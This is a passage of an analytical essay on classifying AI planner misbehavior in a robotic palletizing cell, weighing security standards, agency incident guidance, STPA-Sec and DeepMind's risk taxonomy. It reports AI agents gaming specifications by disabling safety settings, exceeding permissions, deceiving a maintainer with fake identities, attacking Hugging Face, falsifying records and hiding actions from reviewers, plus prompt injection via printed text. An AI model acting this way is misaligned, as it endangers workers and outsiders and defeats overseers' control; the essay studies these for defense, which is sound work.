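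A security engineer can ask what a hostile person would do with the planner's access. In the cell, that person could choose cartons, set the arm's speed and, because of the open setting, redraw the zone. The obvious attack is to shrink the zone and then speed up the arm. The engineer thus finds the route in history C before anything happens, without needing to understand the planner's weights.

ASD similarly recommends that, until standards and evaluation methods mature, organizations assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Worst-case planning restricts commands the planner might never misuse, so the plant may lose output to prevent something that would not have happened. The method also covers only the access that engineers know about. If they haven't noticed that the zone setting is open, they won't consider how an attacker could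 use it.

Treating the planner as a security threat doesn't require believing it is malicious, because the lowest security level, SL 1, already covers casual or coincidental violations. If a technician who mistypes a protection parameter is a security concern, a planner that sends a wrong value can plausibly be considered one too.

This makes even history A a security matter, but it also makes the label less informative. If every mistaken command from software is a violation, security covers much of what functional safety already does. The engineers would still have to work out why the planner misread the lamp.

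### What the security agencies advise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency, ASD's cyber security center and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance concerns agents in IT environments, but its intended readers include critical infrastructure operators.

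ASD and its partners want organizations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. This gives the security view only limited support, because the agencies don't compare cybersecurity with functional safety. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers can use to analyze safety and security together.

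The guidance sorts risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. Behavior risks are the ways agents may "act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". All three night-shift histories fit this group. Misinterpreted intent and unpredictable behavior come close to history A, and prompt injection covers history B.

History C closely resembles an example from ASD and its partners, in which an agent that has to maximize a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. They call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The planner shrinks the zone to avoid slowdowns for much the same reason.

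In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group. The cause is partly an attack and partly a badly designed permission, and the agencies classify the example as a behavior risk without separating the two.

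Some of the agencies' recommendations would apply directly to the cell. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges. If the integrator had applied the second rule to safety settings too, history C could not have happened as described. But the agencies also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A planner that controls an arm near people hardly fits that description, so a manufacturer can't cite the guidance as approval for the cell.

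The NCSC published its own interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization. Earlier that month, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had spoken of unsanctioned actions and "human-like deceptive behaviour" by frontier models, as UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports. The NCSC advises organizations to give each agent a distinct identity with limited and, where possible, short-lived credentials, to monitor it as part of security operations, and to be able to halt it immediately. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also warned against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards.

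In Professional Security, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx summarized the advice as controlling and monitoring what agents do in the same way as what users do. He compared deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. The comparison fits the SL 1 wording on users.

In the cell, a good alert from this kind of monitoring might catch history C before the arm speeds up, because it is unusual for a planner to change a safety setting. Monitoring is less likely to catch histories A and B, where the speed commands look like thousands of earlier ones. To recognize those commands as dangerous, the system would need data showing that a worker was beside the pallet, which ordinary user monitoring doesn't include.

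### A security level for each history

Target levels apply to zones and conduits, so the level assigned to a history depends on the kind of violator the cell would have had to withstand. The table describes each of the three histories using the columns from Schneider Electric's summary of the levels. The entries are judgments about an invented case.

| History | Intent | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Nearest level |
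|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misread lamp | None | Non-intentional | One planner | None | None | SL 1 |
| B: printed carton | Deliberate, by the person who printed it | Simple | One person and a printer | Generic | Unknown | SL 2 |
| C: shrunken zone | No instruction or malice, but not a slip | Simple, because the setting was open | The planner's time on every shift | Possibly specific to control systems | A throughput target | SL 1, 2 or 3, depending on the column |

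History A fits the description of SL 1 almost perfectly, but the level doesn't help much. The planner has permission to set the arm's speed, and it sends a genuine command under its own identity. A higher target level could add stronger proof of who sent the command, but the sender isn't in doubt. The cell lacks a check on whether the command makes sense while someone is clearing a jam.

SL 2 is a reasonable match for the person in history B, who acts deliberately with simple means, but the grade depends on that person's purpose. A shipper might have printed the same sentence as a handling note for its own warehouse, not knowing that another company's planner would read it. The planner would react the same way, but the violation would be coincidental and belong under SL 1. The engineers have to choose the target level before they know who will print such a sentence or for what purpose.

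Engineers would also struggle to apply the usual security measures. The cell can require a technician or a software process to authenticate, but a carton has no credentials. IEC 62443 does let engineers treat the camera's view as a communication path, so they can use the standard to identify where the problem lies. The security level indicates how capable an attacker to expect on that path, but not how to make a planner read a label without obeying it.

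In history C, the columns point to different security levels. They rise together in the standard because human attackers with specialist skills tend to have more resources and stronger motives than someone who makes a mistake. A planner built on a large language model may have learned a great deal about industrial controllers from its training text, which suggests SL 3 skills, but its lack of malicious intent suggests SL 1. The event is weak evidence of the planner's abilities, because anyone on its network could have changed the setting.

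Motivation is the hardest part to specify when treating an AI planner as a security threat. In Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*, Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck argues that organizations built their security programs around human attackers who want cash, control and influence, which let defenders ignore some gaps and concentrate on others. He thinks AI agents don't share those values and are purely goal oriented.

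Mackey's point applies well to the zone setting. A thief gains nothing by shrinking the zone, so a conventional assessment might rank it low. For a planner with a throughput target, though, it is one of the more useful settings in the plant. Mackey works for a security vendor, but the example suggests that engineers who judge motivation by human standards can set the security target too low.

A defender of the security view could drop motivation and choose the level from the highest remaining column, which gives SL 3 for history C. Engineers could support that choice with the regular assessments that ASD and its partners recommend, which test an agent's ability to get past guardrails, monitors and other safeguards. The results would be better evidence than a guess about the planner's motivation. But an updated planner may be more capable than the tested version, so each update could raise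 the target level for a cell even if its other equipment has not changed.

This is a sensible use of the levels, though it departs from their original purpose. ASD and its partners acknowledge that governance mechanisms for human actors don't always work well for autonomous agents, and the levels have the same problem. They describe the person in history B fairly well, but engineers have to decide which columns to ignore before the levels can describe the planner in history C.

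### An adversary that the manufacturer built

Threat models usually place the attacker outside the design, but the planner is part of the product, and in history B it is an asset to protect. Treating it as a threat agent sounds absurd, because it means the manufacturer designs, sells and updates its own adversary.

Security engineers can partly model a misbehaving planner as an insider, someone who works within an organization and misuses legitimate access. ASD and its partners describe a compromised agent in these terms. An integrator could draw a boundary around the planner and treat every command the planner sends across it as potentially hostile, while still protecting the planner from outsiders. Banks similarly require employees they trust to get a second signature.

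The analogy fails in one important respect because a developer can retrain a planner that is wrong about amber lamps, while an employer can't directly change an employee's beliefs. Engineers who treat the planner as a fixed opponent may build good barriers around it but never ask the developer for better recordings. In history A, that would leave the mistake in place at every other plant with the same planner, including plants with weaker barriers. The insider model is useful for deciding what the planner may reach, but it understates the developer's role in correcting the planner.

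The label could also help a manufacturer avoid blame. After history A, it might report an "unauthorized action by an AI agent" and leave out that its training recordings contained no jams. Bernard Montel's complaint about the word "rogue" applies here too. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* repeats it and notes that companies whose agents broke into outside networks had not yet faced any punishment. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control.

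Calling the misbehavior a security threat doesn't, in principle, excuse the manufacturer, because a company that reports an attack still has to explain which vulnerability the attacker exploited. In history B, the manufacturer can truthfully blame a stranger, but it must also explain why its planner follows instructions on cartons. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC had earlier advised teams to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

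Whether this works after an accident depends on who investigates and which records they can see. The motion controller's log looks the same in all three histories, so a manufacturer that prefers the attack explanation could offer that log as evidence of an attack. An investigator would need the camera images, the planner's prompt and the record of changed settings to tell the histories apart, and the training recordings to find the mistake about the lamp.

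## The case for a third category, or for ignoring the cause

Safety engineers can explain history C only if they count a missing rule as a design fault. To grade it, security engineers have to ignore some columns of their own table. Three US agencies have defined a separate category that would cover such an event. Other engineers would stop sorting planner misbehavior by cause and instead write one constraint that the machine has to satisfy, whatever made the planner give the command.

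### Actions that nobody instructed

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. Its central term is "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI. An executive order of 29 September introduced the term for the same technologies that federal law defines as AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. An SI agent therefore doesn't have to outperform people. The agencies use the name for a system that receives information and acts by itself toward a specified goal, which describes the palletizing planner.

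A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organization. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

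"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. An investigator therefore has to find out whether anyone directed the action, but not what the model wanted, if anything.

History C meets the definition because nobody told the planner to change the zone setting, and the change weakened a control that the safety-rated controller relied on. History C also resembles two of the agencies' examples: agents manipulating physical actuators in unauthorized ways, and agents exploiting a misconfiguration that someone introduced by mistake.

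History A is harder to classify. Nobody told the planner to speed up beside a worker, but it had permission to set the arm's speed and it didn't change the safety settings. It broke at most an implicit rule to go slowly near people, and it isn't clear that such a rule defines the scope of the task or protects oversight. If the speed limit held, the event might count as a near-miss.

### A printed instruction counts as an instruction

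In a footnote, the agencies count an action as instructed if it results from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model, and they do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. Lawyers writing in National Law Review describe the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. In history B, the planner followed an attacker's text, so the event falls outside the category. A planner that reacts to a coffee mug because someone trained a hidden trigger into it would also fall outside.

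This exclusion has a practical reason. After an attack, responders can look for an outsider and close the route the attacker used, and ordinary cybersecurity procedures cover both tasks.

But the exclusion covers only adversarial sources. The innocent shipper with the same handling note is neither the planner's operator nor an adversary, so the planner's action counts as uninstructed. As with the security levels, the classification depends on the purpose of someone the investigators may never find.

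Mixed cases are also difficult. Suppose an attacker uses a carton to tell the planner to run at full speed, the safety-rated controller holds the arm back, and the planner then shrinks the zone to comply. The attacker asked for speed and may not have known the zone existed. Under the phrase "primary cause", the zone change could be treated as a control incident within an attack, but the footnote gives no rule for separating the two.

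### The AI system as source instead of target

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardizes information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates laws or security policies. NIST, NSA and CISA use their new term, "control incident", alongside this one. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. A planner that drives a robot arm into a worker may be the source of an incident in which no computer is the target.

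This contrast separates control incidents from attacks better than it separates them from defects. A script with a mistyped line could also overwrite the zone setting, and it too would be the source of the harm. The agencies argue for treating agents differently because of the agents' "nondeterministic nature and capacity for autonomous action". In the palletizing cell, autonomy matters more, because an agent might look for another setting if the integrator locked the zone setting, which a script wouldn't do.

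### Practices for an agent that can learn from the response

The ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Many are standard security measures, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway. One practice is to build controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An integrator who expected this would have had a reason to check whether the planner's network could reach the zone setting.

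The best argument for a separate category comes from the recovery stage. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery" after an incident during training, which means recovering without reinforcing the behavior or making later misbehavior harder to detect. If the developer penalizes the planner in training each time a monitor catches it changing a zone, the planner may learn to leave zones alone, or it may learn to make changes that the monitor misses. This makes the planner different from a worn valve, which doesn't adapt to its repair, and from a human attacker, who adapts but isn't trained by the defender.

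The agencies are also wary of using AI to monitor AI. They advise developers to treat a monitored model's outputs as possible attacks on the monitor. They say investigators collecting evidence should have people verify the key facts and use models from a different family for cross-checks. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports, however, that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organization METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read.

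All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to deployers. CISA's description, which The Vanguard USA quotes, is narrower and focuses on agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, along with other high-risk systems that are not public. A manufacturer of palletizing cells can borrow the definition, but the agencies did not write it for working factories.

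The agencies state that the document is not legal or compliance guidance, but the lawyers in National Law Review expect its practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They also expect the two new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

### NIST's plan for a two-part guide

NIST is considering dividing its main guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, into two parts. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan came out of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST describes the workshop in Internal Report 8621, which it announced on 2 November in a bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident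 Management* (2026). It has set no deadlines for the plan.

In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented an early version of this division at the workshop. They distinguished incidents in which AI is attacked from incidents in which AI causes harm. They classified prompt injection and poisoned training data as attacks, and reward hacking and specification gaming as malfunctions within the harm group.

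That second group also includes criminals who use a model to help build a weapon, so malicious intent does not separate the two groups. They differ in whether someone compromised the security of the AI system itself. The control-incident definition instead depends on whether anyone directed the action, and the two tests sort the night-shift histories differently. The table assumes that NIST keeps the workshop's categories.

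| History | Control incident? | Likely place in the updated guide |
|---|---|---|
| A: misread lamp | Doubtful, because the planner broke at most an implicit rule | Part B, as a malfunction |
| B: printed carton | No, if the person who printed it was an adversary | Part A, as an attack on the planner |
| C: shrunken zone | Yes | Part B, as specification gaming |

Part B would therefore group the misread lamp with the shrunken zone, as the safety view does. It would not replace IEC 61508, because SP 800-61 covers how an organization handles an incident, while IEC 61508 mostly covers how engineers design a system to prevent one. But a plant could record the same event as a systematic failure in its safety file and as an "AI malfunction" in its incident log.

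### Starting from the loss

William Young and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to avoid this sorting before language-model planners existed, in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). They argue that safety and security engineers both try to prevent losses, and that the two fields differ mainly in the intent of whoever causes the loss. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for AI agents.

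The method treats an accident as a failure to enforce a constraint on how the system behaves. Two components can each work as designed and still be dangerous together, as the planner and the safety-rated controller are in history C.

Young and Leveson illustrate the idea with Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed. The constraint is that a centrifuge must never spin above its maximum speed. The unsafe command is to speed up a centrifuge that is at that maximum. A controller might give this command because of a programming error or because an attacker has deceived it. A mechanical limit on the speed would protect the centrifuge in both cases.

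The article supports its argument with examples like this one. They show that one analysis can represent both accidents and attacks, but they don't show that plants using STPA-Sec have fewer of either.

### The speed command, step by step

Engineers begin an STPA-Sec analysis by listing the losses they want to prevent. In the palletizing cell, the most serious is an injury to a worker. Lost production also belongs on the list, because otherwise the best design would be an arm that never moves.

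They then identify the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is the arm moving faster than 0.25 metres per second while a worker is within its reach. Reversing this gives the constraint that the arm must not exceed that speed while a worker is within its reach. Like the stricter version of the safety engineers' rule, the constraint refers to the actual worker, not the scanner's signal.

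Before looking at individual commands, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of what can command what and which information comes back. The planner commands the motion controller and receives data from the cameras. The scanner sends data to the safety-rated controller, which can limit the arm. If the engineers know about the open setting, they also have to draw an arrow from the planner to the zone. That arrow would be a warning that the planner can influence the equipment meant to restrain it.

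For each command, they ask how it could produce the hazard. STPA has four standard possibilities.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example in the cell |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The planner raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second while a worker is within reach |
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | The planner does not lower the speed as a worker walks in |
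| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner lowers the speed only after the worker has reached the pallet |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The planner ends the slow period while the worker is still kneeling |

The first row describes the command from the night shift. In the last step, the engineers write scenarios that explain why the planner might give that command and why the arm might then carry it out. They address security at this step by adding deliberate causes to the accidental ones.

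| Scenario | Why the planner raises the speed | What happens at the safety-rated controller |
|---|---|---|
| History A | It takes the amber lamp to mean that the cell is empty | The scanner detects the worker, and the limit holds if it works |
| History B | It follows the text on the carton | The scanner detects the worker, and the limit holds if it works |
| History C | Its throughput target favors speed, and no rule keeps it from changing the zone | The worker is outside the shrunken zone, so no limit applies |

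All three histories are now scenarios under one constraint, and the engineers did not have to decide whether any of them is a failure or an attack. They can add others, such as a technician who enters the wrong zone size or an attacker's carton that leads the planner to shrink the zone. The last fits awkwardly under the control-incident definition but needs no special treatment here.

The comparison also shows that the cell is weakest at the zone setting, because only history C leaves the worker without the speed limit. Reviewers should deal with that setting first, even if they have no estimate of how likely each scenario is.

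Like worst-case planning in security, STPA-Sec covers only the access that engineers know about. Engineers also can't list everything that might cause a large trained model to issue a command. An incomplete list matters less in STPA-Sec than in a search for faults in the weights, because a barrier that enforces the constraint would also stop a speed command that nobody foresaw.

### Responding before anyone knows the cause

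An investigator has to rule out every adversarial source before calling an action uninstructed and classifying it as a control incident. The night-shift supervisor has a log of the speed command but may be unable to rule out an adversarial source, because the carton with the printed text may already be on a truck.

Replaying the event may not help. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop discussed how AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If a planner speeds up in 2% of jams, the invented rate used earlier, investigators would need fifty replays on average to see it happen once.

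Even specialists with good records cannot always answer every question. After agents took real-world actions during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute could not yet say when its agent had understood that the actions were real, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The US definition avoids this problem because it concerns who directed an action, not what the agent understood.

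It is less helpful when the instructions are vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a test in which Anthropic's prompt set no access boundaries and its model treated real systems as part of the exercise. A throughput target raises the same doubt, because a planner told only to move more cartons has received an instruction of sorts. The agencies cover such cases by including implicit policies, and they advise operators to state the limits of a task clearly. But including implicit policies gives operators a lot of freedom to decide afterwards what they had meant.

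A defender of the category can reply that responders don't need the label at the start. The practices call for automatically stopping the affected agent, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials the agent obtained and preserving the logs, all of which a supervisor can do without knowing the cause. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* adds that incident records should keep observed behavior separate from hypotheses about what an agent intended. The label can then stay provisional until someone has examined the evidence.

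This is a good reply, but it means the category is of little use in the first hours, when a cause-neutral approach is strongest. Others have organized incident response that way. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, group unauthorized decisions and user error with backdoors and data poisoning under the heading "AI incident". Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) proposes to evaluate AI systems by how well people can observe and contain them.

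Ignoring the cause also makes it harder to limit the response. If the supervisor knew that the planner had misread the lamp, the developer could pause only the cells where amber lamps light during jams. If the supervisor knew about the carton, the plant could isolate that shipper's goods. When the cause is unknown, the safe choice is to stop every cell that uses the planner. Japan AISI warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than necessary.

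### The people outside the laboratory

The main public criticism of the October document is that it omits the organizations that agents harm. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorized agent actions at four AI companies between July and October 2026. About half affected an outside party, and none of the affected organizations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

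He also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection and to a gap in the monitoring advice. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts on other systems. Records kept by those systems are valuable because the agent doesn't write them. In the palletizing cell, the equivalent would be a log of settings changes, kept by the safety-rated controller, that the planner can't edit.

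The author's company sells security services, and his higher estimate of more than 80 cases is his own count. But his point about the audience follows from the agencies' own description of that audience. A plant that buys a palletizing cell would have trouble following several of the practices. It may be able to save its logs, but it probably can't preserve the training environment or examine earlier versions of the weights.

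The agencies' defenders can answer that the practices include notifying affected parties, and that an organization an agent breaks into can treat the event as an ordinary intrusion, as the Mitiga co-founder recommends. They can add that further guidance may follow, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST may address agentic AI in future phases. Notification and ordinary intrusion response work for a company with a hacked server, but they offer little to the worker in history C, who has no system to monitor and needed protection before the arm moved.

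### Who repairs the planner and who reports it

STPA-Sec gives that worker a constraint that doesn't specify which company must act. "The arm must not exceed 0.25 metres per second" applies equally to the developer, the integrator and the plant, so each could wait for the others to act.

Engineers can partly solve this with the control structure, which shows who controls each part of the cell. They can make the integrator responsible for the zone setting and the developer responsible for how the planner responds to lamps and printed text. This works well before an accident, when the aim is to prevent every scenario.

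After an accident, the cause matters again. In history A, the developer has to correct the training data and warn other customers. In history B, somebody should look for the person who printed the carton. In history C, the integrator has to lock the setting, and the company that set the throughput target has to change it. Reporting duties may also differ between an attack and a product defect. If the plant's staff recorded only "constraint violated", they would not know which of these steps to take.

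A supporter of STPA-Sec can accept this, because the scenarios give investigators a list of causes to check against the evidence. Much of that evidence may belong to other companies. ExecutiveGov's account of the NIST workshop mentions contract terms on audit rights, incident notification and evidence preservation. Without such terms, the plant might have to depend on the developer's goodwill to learn that no recording in the training data showed a jam.

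## Where the intent lies in each kind of misbehavior

After an accident, a plant has to decide whether to call the planner's developer, the police or both. Engineers traditionally sort such events by intent: safety covers faults and unintended interactions, while security covers deliberate hostile acts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this split in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, but they point out that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's perception.

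An engineer who sees only the failure can't tell whether an attacker's laser or a reflection caused it. Intent still affects what happens next, because an attacker can return with a stronger laser. So intent could separate a fault from a threat even if nobody can detect it in the machine's behavior. With a planner, it's also unclear whose intent to look for.

### An outsider, the operator or the planner

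In the palletizing cell, the intent could belong to an outside person, such as whoever printed the text in history B. It could belong to the operator, meaning the plant and the people authorized to instruct the planner, from the manager who sets the throughput target to the worker at the terminal. Or it could belong to the planner itself, if a trained model can intend anything.

People's intentions can also differ. Someone may want to injure a worker, or only to get past a limit or move more cartons. All three histories could have happened without anyone wanting an injury. The person who printed the carton may have wanted a chaotic night shift, and the manager wanted throughput.

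Whether an act counts as an attack depends on which intention the definition requires. The IEC's 2009 definition requires a deliberate attempt to evade a system's defenses, so intending to get past a limit is enough. A definition that requires an intention to harm would exclude a worker who bypasses a speed limit to get home early.

### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the most detailed attempt to sort AI harms by intent. They are concerned with harms severe enough to damage humanity, far beyond an injury in one palletizing cell. However, they define their four risk areas by features such as which actor has bad intent, and they say the areas apply to AI harms in general. The palletizing examples in this table are invented.

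| Area | What happens | Main driver | Palletizing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A worker with a grudge orders full speed while a colleague is at the pallet |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The planner shrinks the zone to avoid slowdowns |
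| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | The planner speeds up because nobody told it that a technician had removed a guard |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of several people, organizations or systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | Competing plants keep raising their throughput targets to match each other |

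Shah and colleagues drew these boundaries to group harms that need similar countermeasures. They say the areas don't cover every harm and can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights.

The word "knowingly" separates misalignment from mistakes, and Shah and colleagues use it much more broadly than people do in conversation. They call a system misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. It is enough if engineers could train a probe, a small program that detects the factor in the model's internal activity, even if the model can't put the reason into words.

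An extrinsic reason for misbehavior lies in the system's surroundings. In their example, which they call a mistake, an AI system jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral. However, a model that rejects loan applications because of a learned bias is misaligned, as is a stock-trading model that training has led to "honestly believe" its fraudulent trades are legitimate. Most people would hesitate to say that someone with that belief was knowingly doing wrong.

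History C fits misalignment fairly easily under this definition, because the planner's throughput target and its records explain the changed zone. History A is harder. If no camera showed the kneeling worker, the planner lacked the information that amber lamps light during jams in this plant. This resembles another of their examples of a mistake, where an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

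But suppose a camera did show the worker, and a probe could find "person near the pallet" in the planner's internal activity. The planner would then have issued the dangerous command because a learned rule outweighed information it had, which is an intrinsic reason. Shah and colleagues also name goal misgeneralization as one of two sources of misalignment, along with specification gaming. On that basis, the amber-lamp rule could count as misalignment even without evidence from the probe.

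Where the intent lies affects which discipline handles the problem. The researchers leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, outside the scope of their own work. For misalignment, they add defenses inspired by computer security that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. They also argue that defenses built to withstand an adversary should be sufficient against mistakes, so treating a mistake as misalignment mostly costs money. Treating misalignment as a mistake, however, could leave a planner with a way around its limits.

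"Knowingly" therefore describes where the cause of the harm is and implies little about a state of mind. Engineers can use this definition because they can look for causes in weights and training data. However, it makes the phrase "the AI is an adversary" misleading for many of the cases the definition covers, such as a biased loan model, which isn't opposing anyone.

### Two incidents in July 2026

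Two incidents give some evidence about what AI agents do when a limit keeps them from reaching a target. Both involved software agents in cybersecurity tests, not robot planners, and neither agent controlled a machine that could injure anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they weren't 19 independent decisions. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the figures don't describe the versions available to the public.

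In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no real-world harm. AISI attributes the actions to the agent's pursuit of the task and describes the deception as a by-product. No outsider had directed the agent. The operators wanted the challenge solved and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

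A safety engineer could call the missing instruction a design fault. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes did the same thing when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

The other incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally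 impossible.

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, rather than by stealing answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they held a false belief about someone else's software. They attacked it only to get a passing score. An investigator would have found no hostility toward the company, or toward the worker in history C. The planner there had a use for a smaller zone, and the danger to the worker was a side effect.

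### What could show that a planner knew

The most direct evidence is written reasoning that shows a model recognized a limit before crossing it. METR found this in the Hugging Face incident, where agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. If a planner wrote "the zone protects workers and I may not change it" before changing the zone, few people would object to saying it acted "knowingly".

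Written reasoning is often less clear than that. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes published reasoning in which the agent judged that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably real. But it appears to have concluded that the developers it was contacting were part of the test. It may have known that it was acting on a real website without knowing that it was deceiving real people. A single label for the whole episode would hide that difference.

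The records may also be unreliable. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own record, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Many robot planners would leave less to read, because a model that converts images directly into movements doesn't have to write any reasoning.

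Concealment is another possible sign of intent. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the UK test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This would suggest awareness of wrongdoing in a person, and it at least suggests that the model could predict what a reviewer would reject, which a worn valve or a mistyped script can't do. It doesn't establish that the model understood why the reviewer would object, or that it would have recognized a physical danger to someone.

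Good behavior is ambiguous too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Similarly, a planner that leaves the zone alone during acceptance tests may be well trained, or it may be aware that it is being tested.

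A probe could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the planner writes. If it found a signal for "person near the pallet" just before the speed command, that would show that the information was present in the model, but not that it affected the command. To test that, engineers would have to alter the signal, run the planner again and see whether the command changed, which they could do only with access to the weights.

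Training records could explain where a tendency came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehavior, and whether the agent took active steps to deceive people. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Even if investigators found that a training run had rewarded zone changes, this would not show whether the agent changed zones by reflex or as part of a plan.

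No single fact of this kind proves that a planner acted knowingly in the everyday sense. Several together can make that a reasonable description, particularly if a model states a limit, finds a way around it and hides the result. The plant in history C has only a record of a changed setting and a speed command, which is far too little to support that description.

### An innocent label and a hurried worker

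The shipper's handling note is the simplest case that is hard to classify. Under the DeepMind division it can't be misuse, because nobody wanted anything dangerous to happen. It could be a mistake, because nobody told the planner where the note applied, or misalignment, because the planner's training never taught it to distinguish labels from orders.

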